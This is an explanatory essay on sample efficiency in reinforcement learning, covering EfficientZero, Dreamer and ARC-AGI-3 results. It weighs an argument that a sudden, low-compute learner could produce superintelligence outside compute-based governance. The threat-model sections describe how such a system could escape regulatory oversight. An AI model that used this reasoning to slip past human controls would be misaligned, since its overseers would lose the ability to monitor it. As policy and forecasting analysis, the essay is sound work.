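# Sample-efficient reinforcement learning agents, sudden capability gains and the governance of AI

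## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training an AI system by letting it act and adjusting it according to the rewards it receives. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, and AI companies use it to improve large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Most RL agents need an enormous amount of practice. Researchers call an agent sample-efficient if it can learn from only a little.

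Some writers on AI risk think that an agent much more sample-efficient than today's could quickly become dangerously capable without a large data centre. The most important here are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns. If they are right, forecasts that extrapolate computing power would fail to predict this change, and laws that impose duties based on computing power would fail to cover it. The writers who make this argument disagree about parts of it.

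### Learning a video game

In a brick-breaking video game, a paddle slides along the bottom of the screen, a ball bounces off it, and each brick the ball breaks scores a point. The agent is the program that plays the game. At each time step it receives the screen as a grid of pixel values, chooses an action (left, right or stay) and gets a numerical reward, which is 1 if a brick broke and 0 if not. A sample consists of the screen, action, reward and next screen from one time step. The agent's goal is a high total of future reward. Designers usually discount later points slightly, so that a point *k* steps away counts as γ^*k* points now, with γ just below 1.

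A model-free agent learns directly which actions pay. In the textbook method, Q-learning, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each sample it nudges that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, the "max" takes the highest rating among the actions available there, and α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the agent rates "left" at 2.0 points, moves left, breaks a brick for 1 point and lands in a situation whose best action it rates at 3.0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the bracket comes to 1 + 2.7 − 2.0 = 1.7, and the new estimate is 2.17. The change is kept small because one outcome may be luck. Each update also carries the effect of a reward back only one step, so a clever move made forty steps before the brick broke is credited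 slowly. The agent therefore needs many samples, though engineers can reduce (but not remove) this need by storing old samples and replaying them.

Unlike that agent, a model-based agent learns to predict where the ball will be next. It trains a world model, which takes the current situation and an action and predicts the likely next situation and reward. The agent can then plan by running the model forward through many possible sequences of moves before it acts. It can also practise inside the model, generating thousands of imagined steps and applying the update above to them.

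Model-based RL needs fewer samples partly because imagined steps use no real play, and partly because the agent can learn from every real step, even when the score doesn't change, by checking its prediction against the whole next screen. Imagined steps do require extra computation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a system, and it includes the operations spent on imagined steps, which the sample count leaves out. If the world model is inaccurate, the agent also quickly learns the wrong things from it.

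Any count of samples depends on when the counting starts. A standard test gives an agent 100,000 steps on each Atari game, about two hours of play, and compares it with people who have practised for a similar time. But the people have already spent years watching objects fall and bounce, while the agent described in the explainer *EfficientZero* began with random values. What a learner knows or assumes before it sees the data being counted is called its prior.

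LLMs make the problem worse because they can learn in context, which means adapting to new information within a session without any change to the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A chatbot that picks up an invented card game from a page of rules has learned the game from very little data, but it also draws on earlier training on trillions of words. Whether it counts as sample-efficient depends on whether that earlier training data is included.

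### Data, computation and research effort

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how few arithmetic operations it needs to reach that level. Human research effort, which is separate from both, is the person-years that go into inventing the algorithm and making it work.

Sample efficiency and compute efficiency are easy to confuse. In 2021, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI progress to be fairly gradual, argued with Yudkowsky over a new Atari result. Yudkowsky wanted to measure the advance by how many times more samples, or how many times more computation, the previous best method would have needed. These are different measures, and a method can score well on one and badly on the other. Much writing on "algorithmic progress" concerns only computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood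 driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for the same capability, and counts better data as one way of achieving it.

An invented example keeps the quantities apart. Three learners reach the same score on the brick game.

| Learner | Samples | Operations per sample | Training compute (FLOP) | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 million | 1 billion | 10^16 | 2 person-years |
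| Heavy planner | 100,000 | 1 trillion | 10^17 | 10 person-years |
| Light planner | 100,000 | 10 billion | 10^15 | 60 person-years |

The heavy planner needs a hundredth of the model-free agent's data and ten times its compute, because it simulates so much between real moves. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether data or compute is scarcer. Game frames from a simulator are plentiful, so the model-free agent would do fine. A physical robot can break, so 10 million trials might be infeasible and the heavy planner would be a much better choice. The light planner needs less data and less compute than the model-free agent, but in this example it took thirty times the research effort to find.

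A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply. If a regulator set one at 5 × 10^16 FLOP, the heavy planner would be over it and the model-free agent would be under it. So sample efficiency alone does not help a developer stay under a threshold, and can push them over it. Only the light planner is the kind of system the argument about governance needs, because it uses little compute as well as little data.

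EfficientZero is a real example of this trade. A commenter in *Misc questions about EfficientZero* describes the agent as a tiny network attached to planning that uses an extremely large amount of compute. The size of the learner also matters, since a larger network needs more operations per sample. People blind from birth learn from far less data than LLMs do, according to *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), but the same post reports no evidence that biology needs fewer parameters (roughly, weights or synapses) for similar performance. A machine that learned from as little data as the brain does might still need a huge network.

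Even if nobody finds a new kind of learner, training to a given performance gets cheaper over time, because hardware improves and algorithms use it better (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Pilz, Heim and Brown use the term "access effect" for one consequence, that more actors can afford to reach that performance. Falling costs alone are enough to support a slow version of the worry about governance, but the argument examined here concerns a fast version.

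### The five premises

1. **Learners far more sample-efficient than today's are possible.** The usual evidence is the human brain, which learns from a single lifetime of experience.

2. **They would also need little compute.** This is a claim about total operations. It requires the light planner of the example, scaled up to general intelligence, on hardware that a great many people could buy.

3. **One could emerge suddenly from a small or neglected effort.** The breakthrough might come from a handful of researchers working on toy problems while nearly all the money goes elsewhere. They would have found a new paradigm, meaning a family of learning algorithms with its own relation between compute, data and performance.

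4. **Little further work would separate its first impressive results from superintelligence.** Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. The premise implies a very short takeoff, the period in which AI passes from modest effects on the world to far surpassing humans.

5. **Governance that depends on large, visible compute would then fail.** Compute governance means regulating AI by monitoring or limiting chips, data centres and training compute. It works only if dangerous training needs a lot of them.

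The last premise depends almost entirely on the claim that the learner needs little compute. If a learner were extremely sample-efficient but planned so heavily that it still filled a data centre, an inspector who already had access could find and count the chips, even if the breakthrough was a surprise and the rise was quick. If training instead came to need little compute over fifteen years and in full view, rules based on compute would become less effective, but governments would have time to write different ones. The frightening case therefore requires both low compute needs and sudden change.

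Premise 5 also includes a factual claim about how governments currently regulate AI, and this claim is reasonably well supported. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) states that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft relies heavily on the belief that more compute and data in pretraining (the first, largest stage of an LLM's training) drive progress. It adds that recent events have undermined this belief.

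For forecasting, the argument depends mainly on the idea of a new paradigm. Forecasters who extrapolate compute rely on scaling laws, the measured curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes argued that if the brain runs a fundamentally different kind of learning algorithm from a deep neural network, there is no reason to expect the two to share those curves. This seems right, but showing that the old curves would not apply doesn't establish whether the new ones would be better or worse, or by how much.

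### Who holds what

Byrnes comes closest to holding all five premises. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicts that LLMs will never reach superintelligence and that a different, brain-like paradigm will. The claims of tiny compute and tiny research effort are his. He guesses that training from scratch will take something like one gaming graphics card, and that getting from the paradigm's first impressive results to superintelligence will take no more than about 30 person-years. The second guess excludes the work of getting to those first results, which he thinks will be hard.

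Yudkowsky's position is looser and, on compute, more cautious. In the 2021 exchange he placed the Atari result, which came from model-based RL, in "the central contemporary model for approaching AGI" (artificial general intelligence), though he acknowledged that this was his own view of the field. He expects abilities to arrive in jumps, once enough pieces of general intelligence work together. Holden Karnofsky, another participant, asked him whether a group with a small budget might overtake the billion-dollar laboratories using little computing power. Yudkowsky replied that this was possible in principle but probably not what he mainly expected. He thought it much likelier that some step would go from impossible to possible "with a lot of computing power". The basement scenario, as a forecast, comes from Byrnes or from Yudkowsky's earlier views.

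The two also differ over recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Byrnes says that Yudkowsky has historically put a lot of weight on it. Byrnes expects a steep rise even without it because, in his view, an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already have the general competence that makes it dangerous. The loop might then shorten an already short period.

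One can accept the premise about sample efficiency and reject most of the rest of the argument. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) sets out a plan in which AI first becomes superintelligent at AI research inside a data centre and then produces a highly sample-efficient learner. In this plan, the learner comes from a large, conspicuous effort rather than a small, hidden one, at the end of an acceleration that compute made possible.

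Yudkowsky does not seem to have connected sample efficiency to regulation in any single text. The closest he comes is in *Why a research ban?*, a page he and Nate Soares published online to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They warn that if powerful AI ever became trainable on widely available consumer hardware, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would become onerous and would fail sooner. They conclude that research into more efficient algorithms must also stop. This is close to the premise about governance, but they mean computational efficiency and make no claim about how much experience the AI would need.

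His later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) allows that superintelligence might come directly from research breakthroughs, or from LLMs that become good enough at improving AI designs to start a cascade. He sketches a law that would gather the "hugely expensive specialized chips" behind large AIs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He does not mention sample efficiency. Such a law can stop dangerous training only while that training needs these chips, and Byrnes thinks it eventually won't need them.

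## How existing agents learn from few trials

Researchers compare sample-efficient agents mostly on Atari 100k, the test described earlier, which uses 26 games from the Atari 2600 console. The agent gets two hours of play per game, or 100,000 steps. The simulator repeats each action for four frames, so this comes to 400,000 frames.

Earlier agents needed far more experience. DeepMind's DQN, which showed that one algorithm could learn many Atari games from the pixels, used 200 million frames per game, or about 925 hours of play. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi, played 21 million games in training. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

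Points in one Atari game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalized score:

normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

An agent that presses buttons at random gets a normalized score of 0, and one that matches the human reference gets 1. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5, so an agent with 16.1 points gets 0.5. Papers report the mean and median of these scores over the 26 games.

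SimPLe, published in 2019, was the first agent to do reasonably well under these limits. It learned to predict the game's video and practised inside its own predictions, but its median score was only 0.14. Other researchers then showed that a well-tuned model-free agent could do about as well, and model-free agents performed best for the next two years. The best of them, SPR, reached a median of 0.42. Many researchers came to doubt that learning a world model reduced the amount of data an agent needed when the input was images. Ye and colleagues removed much of that doubt in 2021 with EfficientZero.

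### EfficientZero, step by step

EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a world model and plans with it. One of MuZero's networks turns the screen into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. Another, the dynamics network, uses a latent state and an action to predict the reward and the next latent state, rather than the next picture. Two more outputs estimate which actions are promising (the policy) and how much future reward to expect (the value).

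Before each move the agent runs a tree search through imagined futures. It starts from the present latent state, picks an action, runs the dynamics network to get the next state, and continues until it comes to a state that it hasn't yet explored. There it takes the value estimate and uses it to update the estimates for the actions that led there. Then it starts again from the top. At each branch it picks the action with the highest

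Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the current estimate for the action, P(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives it, N(s) counts all the visits to actions at that branch and N(s, a) counts the visits to this one. The factor *c* rises slowly as visits accumulate, but it can stand at 1.25 here. Suppose "right" has an estimate of 0.6, a policy probability of 0.8 and 15 visits, while "left" has 0.5, 0.2 and a single visit. "Right" comes to 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 and "left" to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the search tries "left" next even though "right" looks better so far.

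When the search ends, the number of visits to each move is usually a better guide to which move is best than the policy's initial estimate. The agent uses these counts to choose its move and trains the policy to reproduce them, so that later searches start from a better estimate.

When Ye and colleagues ran MuZero on the benchmark with only 100,000 steps, it reached a mean score of 0.56 and a median of 0.23, worse than SPR, which does no planning. They traced the poor result largely to the world model and made three changes.

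The most important change is a consistency loss (a loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce). MuZero's dynamics network learns only from errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies. In Breakout most steps bring no reward, so a network that always predicts zero is nearly always right without learning anything about the ball. The value and policy targets don't help much early on, because they come from the agent's own poor estimates. EfficientZero therefore also compares the predicted next state with an encoding of the screen that actually came next. The dynamics network makes this prediction from the encoded current screen and the action the agent took. Training moves the prediction towards the encoding of the actual screen, and does the same for predictions up to five steps ahead.

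A reward is a single number, while the latent state has at least a few hundred, each of which can be wrong by a different amount. If the dynamics network puts the ball slightly too high, the comparison registers an error on that frame and shows which way to correct it. A reward prediction would reveal the mistake only much later, when the ball missed the paddle, and wouldn't show what caused it. Many of the numbers in the latent state vary together, so a state of 500 numbers doesn't hold 500 times as much information as a reward, but the extra signal requires no extra play.

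This could fail if the encoder turned every screen into the same list of numbers, because the predictions would always match but the model would be useless. To prevent this, EfficientZero borrows a technique from SimSiam, a method for learning from unlabelled images. Training adjusts the prediction towards the encoding of the real next screen, but not the encoding towards the prediction. SPR had already used a similar loss to improve how a model-free agent encodes the screen, but EfficientZero also uses the resulting model to plan.

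To see how the consistency loss had affected the model, Ye and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a decoder that reconstructs the screen from a latent state. For networks trained without the loss, the decoder could reconstruct the current screen but not the predicted ones. Adding the loss made the predicted screens recognisable too. So with this little data, MuZero had been searching through predicted states that bore little relation to the game.

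The next change concerns the timing of rewards. In Pong, if a player stands still while the ball approaches, anyone can see that the point is lost, but it is hard to tell on exactly which frame the loss will register. A network that must predict the reward at every single step makes many small timing errors, and the search adds them up. Yet the search never needs the individual rewards. It needs only their discounted sum along the imagined path, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix:

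r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1)

EfficientZero predicts this sum directly with a small recurrent network, which reads the imagined states in order and keeps a running memory. Ye and colleagues trained this predictor and a step-by-step one on the same fixed set of 100,000 Pong steps. The step-by-step predictor fitted its training data better but had a much larger error five steps ahead on new data, because it had memorised the timings in the training data.

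The last change is to how the agent reuses old experience. MuZero stores past play and learns from it again and again. To judge how good an old situation was, it adds up the next few recorded rewards and then adds a value estimate for the situation in which they end. The trouble is that the recorded moves come from an earlier and weaker version of the agent. If that version dropped the ball three steps later, the situation looks bad, even if the current version would have returned the ball easily. EfficientZero counts fewer recorded rewards the older the recording is, and then runs a fresh search with its current networks from the point where it stopped counting:

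target = u₀ + γ u₁ + … + γ^(l−1) u_(l−1) + γ^l · v_search

Here the *u*'s are recorded rewards, *l* is smaller for older recordings, and v_search is the value from the new search. In one game, Up'n Down, the method lowered the average error of the targets modestly, from 0.657 to 0.569, but it doubles the computation spent on re-analysing old play.

Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn and ran all 26 games again.

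| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| Without the old-data correction | 1.47 | 0.84 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.48 | 0.55 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| MuZero | 0.56 | 0.23 |

They found that when data is plentiful, the consistency loss still speeds up learning, the value prefix helps mainly at the start, and the correction for old data is unnecessary. So most of the gain came from learning more from each frame rather than from planning, which MuZero already did.

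### What the Atari scores mean

The published figures for EfficientZero differ slightly, even within the paper. The abstract and the results table give a mean of 1.943 and a median of 1.090, while the text of the results section gives 1.904 and 1.160. The first pair matches the mean and median calculated from the table's scores for individual games. DQN reaches a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 on the same games with 500 times as much data.

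Two games inflate EfficientZero's mean score. In Breakout it scores 414 points, and its margin over random play is 14.3 times the human margin. In Demon Attack its margin is 7.1 times the human one. These two games supply more than 40 per cent of the total over all 26, and without them the mean falls to about 1.2. The agent beats the human reference in 14 games but often falls far short in the other 12. It scores 809 points against 7,128 in Alien, 1,100 against 42,055 in Seaquest, and 97 against 69,571 in Private Eye, where random play gets 25. It also scores lower than SPR in several games, including Frostbite and Kangaroo.

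In the detective game Private Eye, the player drives around a city looking for clues and needs a long run of correct moves to score well. An agent that has almost never reached a reward has almost no data from which to learn where the rewards are, and it can't learn what a detective should look for just by building a better world model of the streets. A person can probably guess most of what to look for from the game's title. EfficientZero does best in games such as Breakout and Pong, which give quick feedback and reward fast, accurate reactions.

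A "superhuman" median here means the agent did slightly better than people with two hours' practice in a little over half of the games. The result was still a large advance in 2021, and some readers took it as a sign that AI progress could be sudden.

### Later agents

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the mean to 2.43 and the median to 1.29 while simulating only 32 states per search. It beats the human reference in 15 of the 26 games, one more than the original, but still scores about 100 on Private Eye. Its larger contribution was to widen the range of tasks by handling continuous movements, such as those of a robot's joints, directly, where the original had to divide each one into five settings. On simulated control tasks seen through a camera, with 200,000 steps, it averaged 726 points against 499 for DreamerV3, its strongest rival in that test. When the agents received the exact positions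 of the joints instead of images, another agent, TD-MPC2, scored slightly higher than V2 (741 against 723).

DreamerV3 is one of a series of agents that also learn a latent world model but don't search it before each move. They train a policy on long imagined sequences and then follow that policy. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes a strict form of this scheme, in which real play is used only to build the model and all the trial and error happens inside it. The early Dreamer agents were strong but not especially data-efficient. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes a long chain of steps, from wood to stone to iron, and DreamerV3 learned to do it through live play without human examples. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned the task from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the live game during training.

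Dreamer 4 is hard to place on the Atari scale because it learned from recordings, with no trials of its own. The recordings ran to more than a thousand times the two-hour allowance, and more hours than DQN spent on a game. For the fragile robot in the earlier example, only the agent's own trials matter, and recordings of other people's attempts may be easy to get. But Dreamer 4 is weak evidence that an agent can learn from very little information of any kind.

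Work on Atari 100k has continued in 2026, mostly with smaller gains. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports new best results on two measures that limit the influence of games like Breakout: the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging, and the average shortfall from human level. The paper's world model breaks the screen into discrete symbols, roughly as an LLM breaks up text. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reached a normalized score of 1.10, less than half of V2's mean, but did so with one network trained on all 26 games. Most earlier work trained a separate network for each game.

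Agents have improved little on the hard games. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), the best agent scored 1,205 in Alien and 292 in Amidar, against human reference scores of 7,128 and 1,720. On a scale where random play is 0 per cent and the human reference is 100 per cent, those scores are about 15 and 16 per cent. EfficientZero reached about 8 per cent in each game five years earlier. The new agent builds on BBF, a model-free agent from 2023, so world models have not clearly outperformed model-free methods. In Alien, the new agent's lead over BBF is smaller than the spread between its own training runs.

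An agent can score well without understanding the game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) sets out a stricter test: reproduce a published agent, freeze its final world model, train a new policy from scratch inside that model, and measure how well the new policy plays the real game. An agent's world model needs to be accurate only in the situations the agent usually reaches. A new policy will reach other situations, and will learn the wrong behavior if the model is inaccurate there. The paper's title indicates that a strong Pong agent can have a weak world model. This gives some reason to doubt that sample-efficient agents will carry what they have learned over to new tasks.

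### Learning within a session: ARC-AGI-3

Meanwhile, LLMs were becoming able to learn new games by a quite different route. The main measure of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation, whose co-founder François Chollet devised the original ARC puzzles, wants to know how efficiently an AI system acquires a new skill.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games, each with several levels. At every turn the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It gets no rules, no stated goal and no running score. It must try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the benchmark's launch that people with no instructions had solved all 135 games.

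The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with a person. For each level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI system needs 20, it gets 25 per cent, and if it needs 100 it gets 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight. The square punishes systems that try everything until something works, and the cap means that brilliant play on one level cannot make up for failure on another, as Breakout does in the Atari mean. Only actions that change the game count. A system can think for as long as it likes between them, so the test measures experience and ignores computation.

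Sources differ on the human figure used in the fraction. The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, uses the median player among those who completed the level, an easier standard.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model failed. ARC Prize's paper first gave the best score as 0.37 per cent, and its revised version a month later gave 0.50 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models did no better in the spring, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly.

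| Model (2026) | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch (March) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures in the right-hand column come from the ARC Prize leaderboard, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. They almost certainly belong in that column, because the leaderboard's 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 matches that model's result with OpenAI's features. The standard-harness scores for the last three models are less well supported, because they come from a single news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

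A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI had complained about this difference in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 38.3 per cent once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder compared this with the official 7.8 per cent, but the tripling in OpenAI's title fits better with the 13.3 per cent that Sol had scored on the public practice games. Chollet accepted such general settings as fair, provided they are available to all customers and not built for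 the benchmark.

Memory makes a large difference. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent at maximum effort under the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent mixes the two conditions, and that TNW had made the same mistake. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months, is still very fast.

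The action counts are the most direct evidence on sample efficiency. With its memory features on, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

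### Two ways of building a world model

An LLM can do in a few dozen moves what takes an Atari agent 100,000 steps. Like the Atari agent, it seems to build a world model, but it does so in writing. In its notes, Astra recorded where the objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next, using a compressed notation that it made up as it played. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a navigation program, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols, along with a program that compared its predictions with what had happened.

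Others have built this method into the harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against the record of play, and use it to plan, all without changing the models' weights. The 99 per cent score needs some discounting because it is self-reported, covers only the public games, and comes from a procedure that reran any game scoring below 80 with another model and kept the better result. Still, one of the models they used, Claude Opus 4.8, came out before the summer's sharp rise in scores, so models apparently had much of the ability already and needed a way to use it.

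Like EfficientZero's consistency loss, the check in these programs compares the predicted next state with the actual one and uses the difference to correct the model. But EfficientZero corrects its model through a very large number of tiny changes to its weights, while an LLM can rewrite a rule after one wrong prediction. If a guard turns left at a wall, the LLM can write "guards turn left at walls", and the rule then covers every guard and every wall. An Atari network needs training on many such encounters before its predictions improve for guards and walls in general.

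This works partly because the games are deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one observation is enough to learn it. The Q-learning agent in the earlier example had to update its estimates slowly because any single outcome might have been luck, and an LLM in a noisy environment would also need repeated observations. ARC Prize notes that the games are closed-ended and tightly bounded, and does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

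This approach also works because an LLM starts with a great deal of knowledge. Its training data covers mazes, guards, keys and levers, and it can write programs. It learns from far fewer actions than EfficientZero, but, as with the card game described earlier, counting actions leaves out the LLM's training data, which is vastly larger than the experience of any Atari agent or any person.

Some of the LLMs' knowledge may be specific to this sort of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did. The researcher Guanghan Ning ran Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over its predecessor. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5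 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it had recognised the game rather than learned the rules by playing. When a game combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. No comparable test of Astra has appeared, so it is not known how much of Astra's success comes from recognising games.

Smaller models give mixed evidence on whether in-context learning of this quality depends on a very large prior. On the November leaderboard, several cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, are still below 3 per cent, which would fit the view that it does. But ARC Prize (2026) gave its first prize for open-source entries in June to Tufa Labs, whose entry used a small open-source LLM that plays by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.6 per cent. If that is right, a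 good method can make up for a considerable difference in model size.

All of these systems had prior training on text. The closest test of a system without it comes from ARC-AGI-2, the older set of static puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Faisal reports that a network of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 per cent on its public leaderboard. The leading LLMs score above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. A tiny network without training on internet text can therefore infer some new rules from a few examples, but it was presumably trained on many puzzles of the same kind.

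## Whether much better learners than today's are possible

Premise 1 requires a learner that reaches broad competence from little total experience. EfficientZero lacks the breadth, and GPT-6 Astra needed far too much text. Yudkowsky has argued that even a little data contains far more information than people get out of it. Byrnes argues that the human brain is already a learner of this kind.

### Three frames of a falling apple

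Yudkowsky made his argument in 2008 through a short story, *That Alien Message*. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, timed so that their light reaches Earth in a pattern. The people in the story, whose average IQ is 140, collect about four million bits and find that they describe a grid. A second and a third grid follow at ten-year intervals. Physicists conclude that the grids show objects in a five-dimensional space. They learn from the second grid that the objects move, and from the third how their motion changes. By the fifth, they can predict almost everything they receive.

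Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. Detecting acceleration takes at least three frames, because two show only how far the apple has moved.

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, published a long reply in 2023. Part of it concerns redundancy. Once twenty frames have established that the apple accelerates steadily, the next one adds almost nothing, and a sharper camera wouldn't help much either.

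The larger problem is that too many theories fit the video. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's theory, that masses attract each other, looks worse than either, because it requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. Two apples falling side by side would even seem to count against it, since they show no sign of moving toward each other. They do attract each other, but far too weakly to see. If two 100-gram apples are half a metre apart, the attraction moves each by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, while a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. (titotal's figure for the distance moved is ten times smaller, because of an error in converting the force to an acceleration.) To measure this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish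 had to build a special balance with a 160-kilogram ball and shield it from the air.

Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Physicists needed observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing close to the Sun, and a video of an apple shows neither. titotal also revealed that the apple and grass pictured in the post were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither theory.

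titotal was attacking a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. On titotal's reading, the AI would give the correct theories a high probability. Yudkowsky wrote only that it would have general relativity under consideration, and a good enough mathematician might do that without seeing an apple at all. But on this weaker reading the example is much less alarming, since an AI that has the right theory somewhere on a long list can't yet do anything with it. titotal seems to be right about what three frames could establish. The broader claim, that people learn far less from their observations than they could, survives the criticism, and premise 1 needs nothing stronger.

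### Solomonoff induction and the prior

Yudkowsky measures human learning against Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence. Solomonoff induction treats every hypothesis as a computer program that prints a sequence of observations, and it favors simpler theories by giving shorter programs more weight. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The learner runs all the programs, discards those whose output contradicts what it has seen, and predicts the next observation by a weighted vote among the rest.

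This learner provably needs little data. Suppose the program that produces the observations is K bits long. It starts with weight 2^−K, and the learner never discards it, so the total surviving weight can never fall below 2^−K. Each time the vote gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, at least half of the surviving weight disappears, so this can happen at most K times. If a 1,000-bit program generates the learner's world, the vote will give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, however long the learner watches.

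However, Solomonoff induction requires unlimited computation. There are about 10^301 programs of up to 1,000 bits, and no general method can tell which of them will ever print the next observation and which will run forever without doing so. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in his essay and asks the reader to imagine infinite computing power. Solomonoff induction is therefore good evidence that a shortage of data need not hold a learner back, but it is not evidence that anyone could build such a learner with a feasible amount of computing power.

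The theory also explains why the amount of data a learner needs depends on its prior. Suppose a game follows one of 2^20 possible rules, about a million, and each observation answers one yes-or-no question. Each answer can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability, so a learner that starts with all the rules equally likely needs at least 20 observations to find the right one. A second learner puts half of its probability on eight of the rules and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. If the right rule is among the eight, it starts with a probability of 1/16, and about 4 observations may be enough. If it isn't, the learner needs about 21, only one more than the first learner. But a learner that gives every rule outside the eight zero probability will never find the right rule if it is one of those.

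So a learner with a good prior can be five times as sample-efficient as another that reasons equally well. Sample efficiency depends partly on how well a learner's assumptions match the world, and no set of assumptions can favour every possible world. The observations also have to distinguish between the remaining theories, and this was titotal's objection to the apple example. Gravity can be described briefly, but a program that prints the video must also describe a camera, a planet and an apple. The learner would use much of the data to choose between versions of those.

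### One lifetime against one training run

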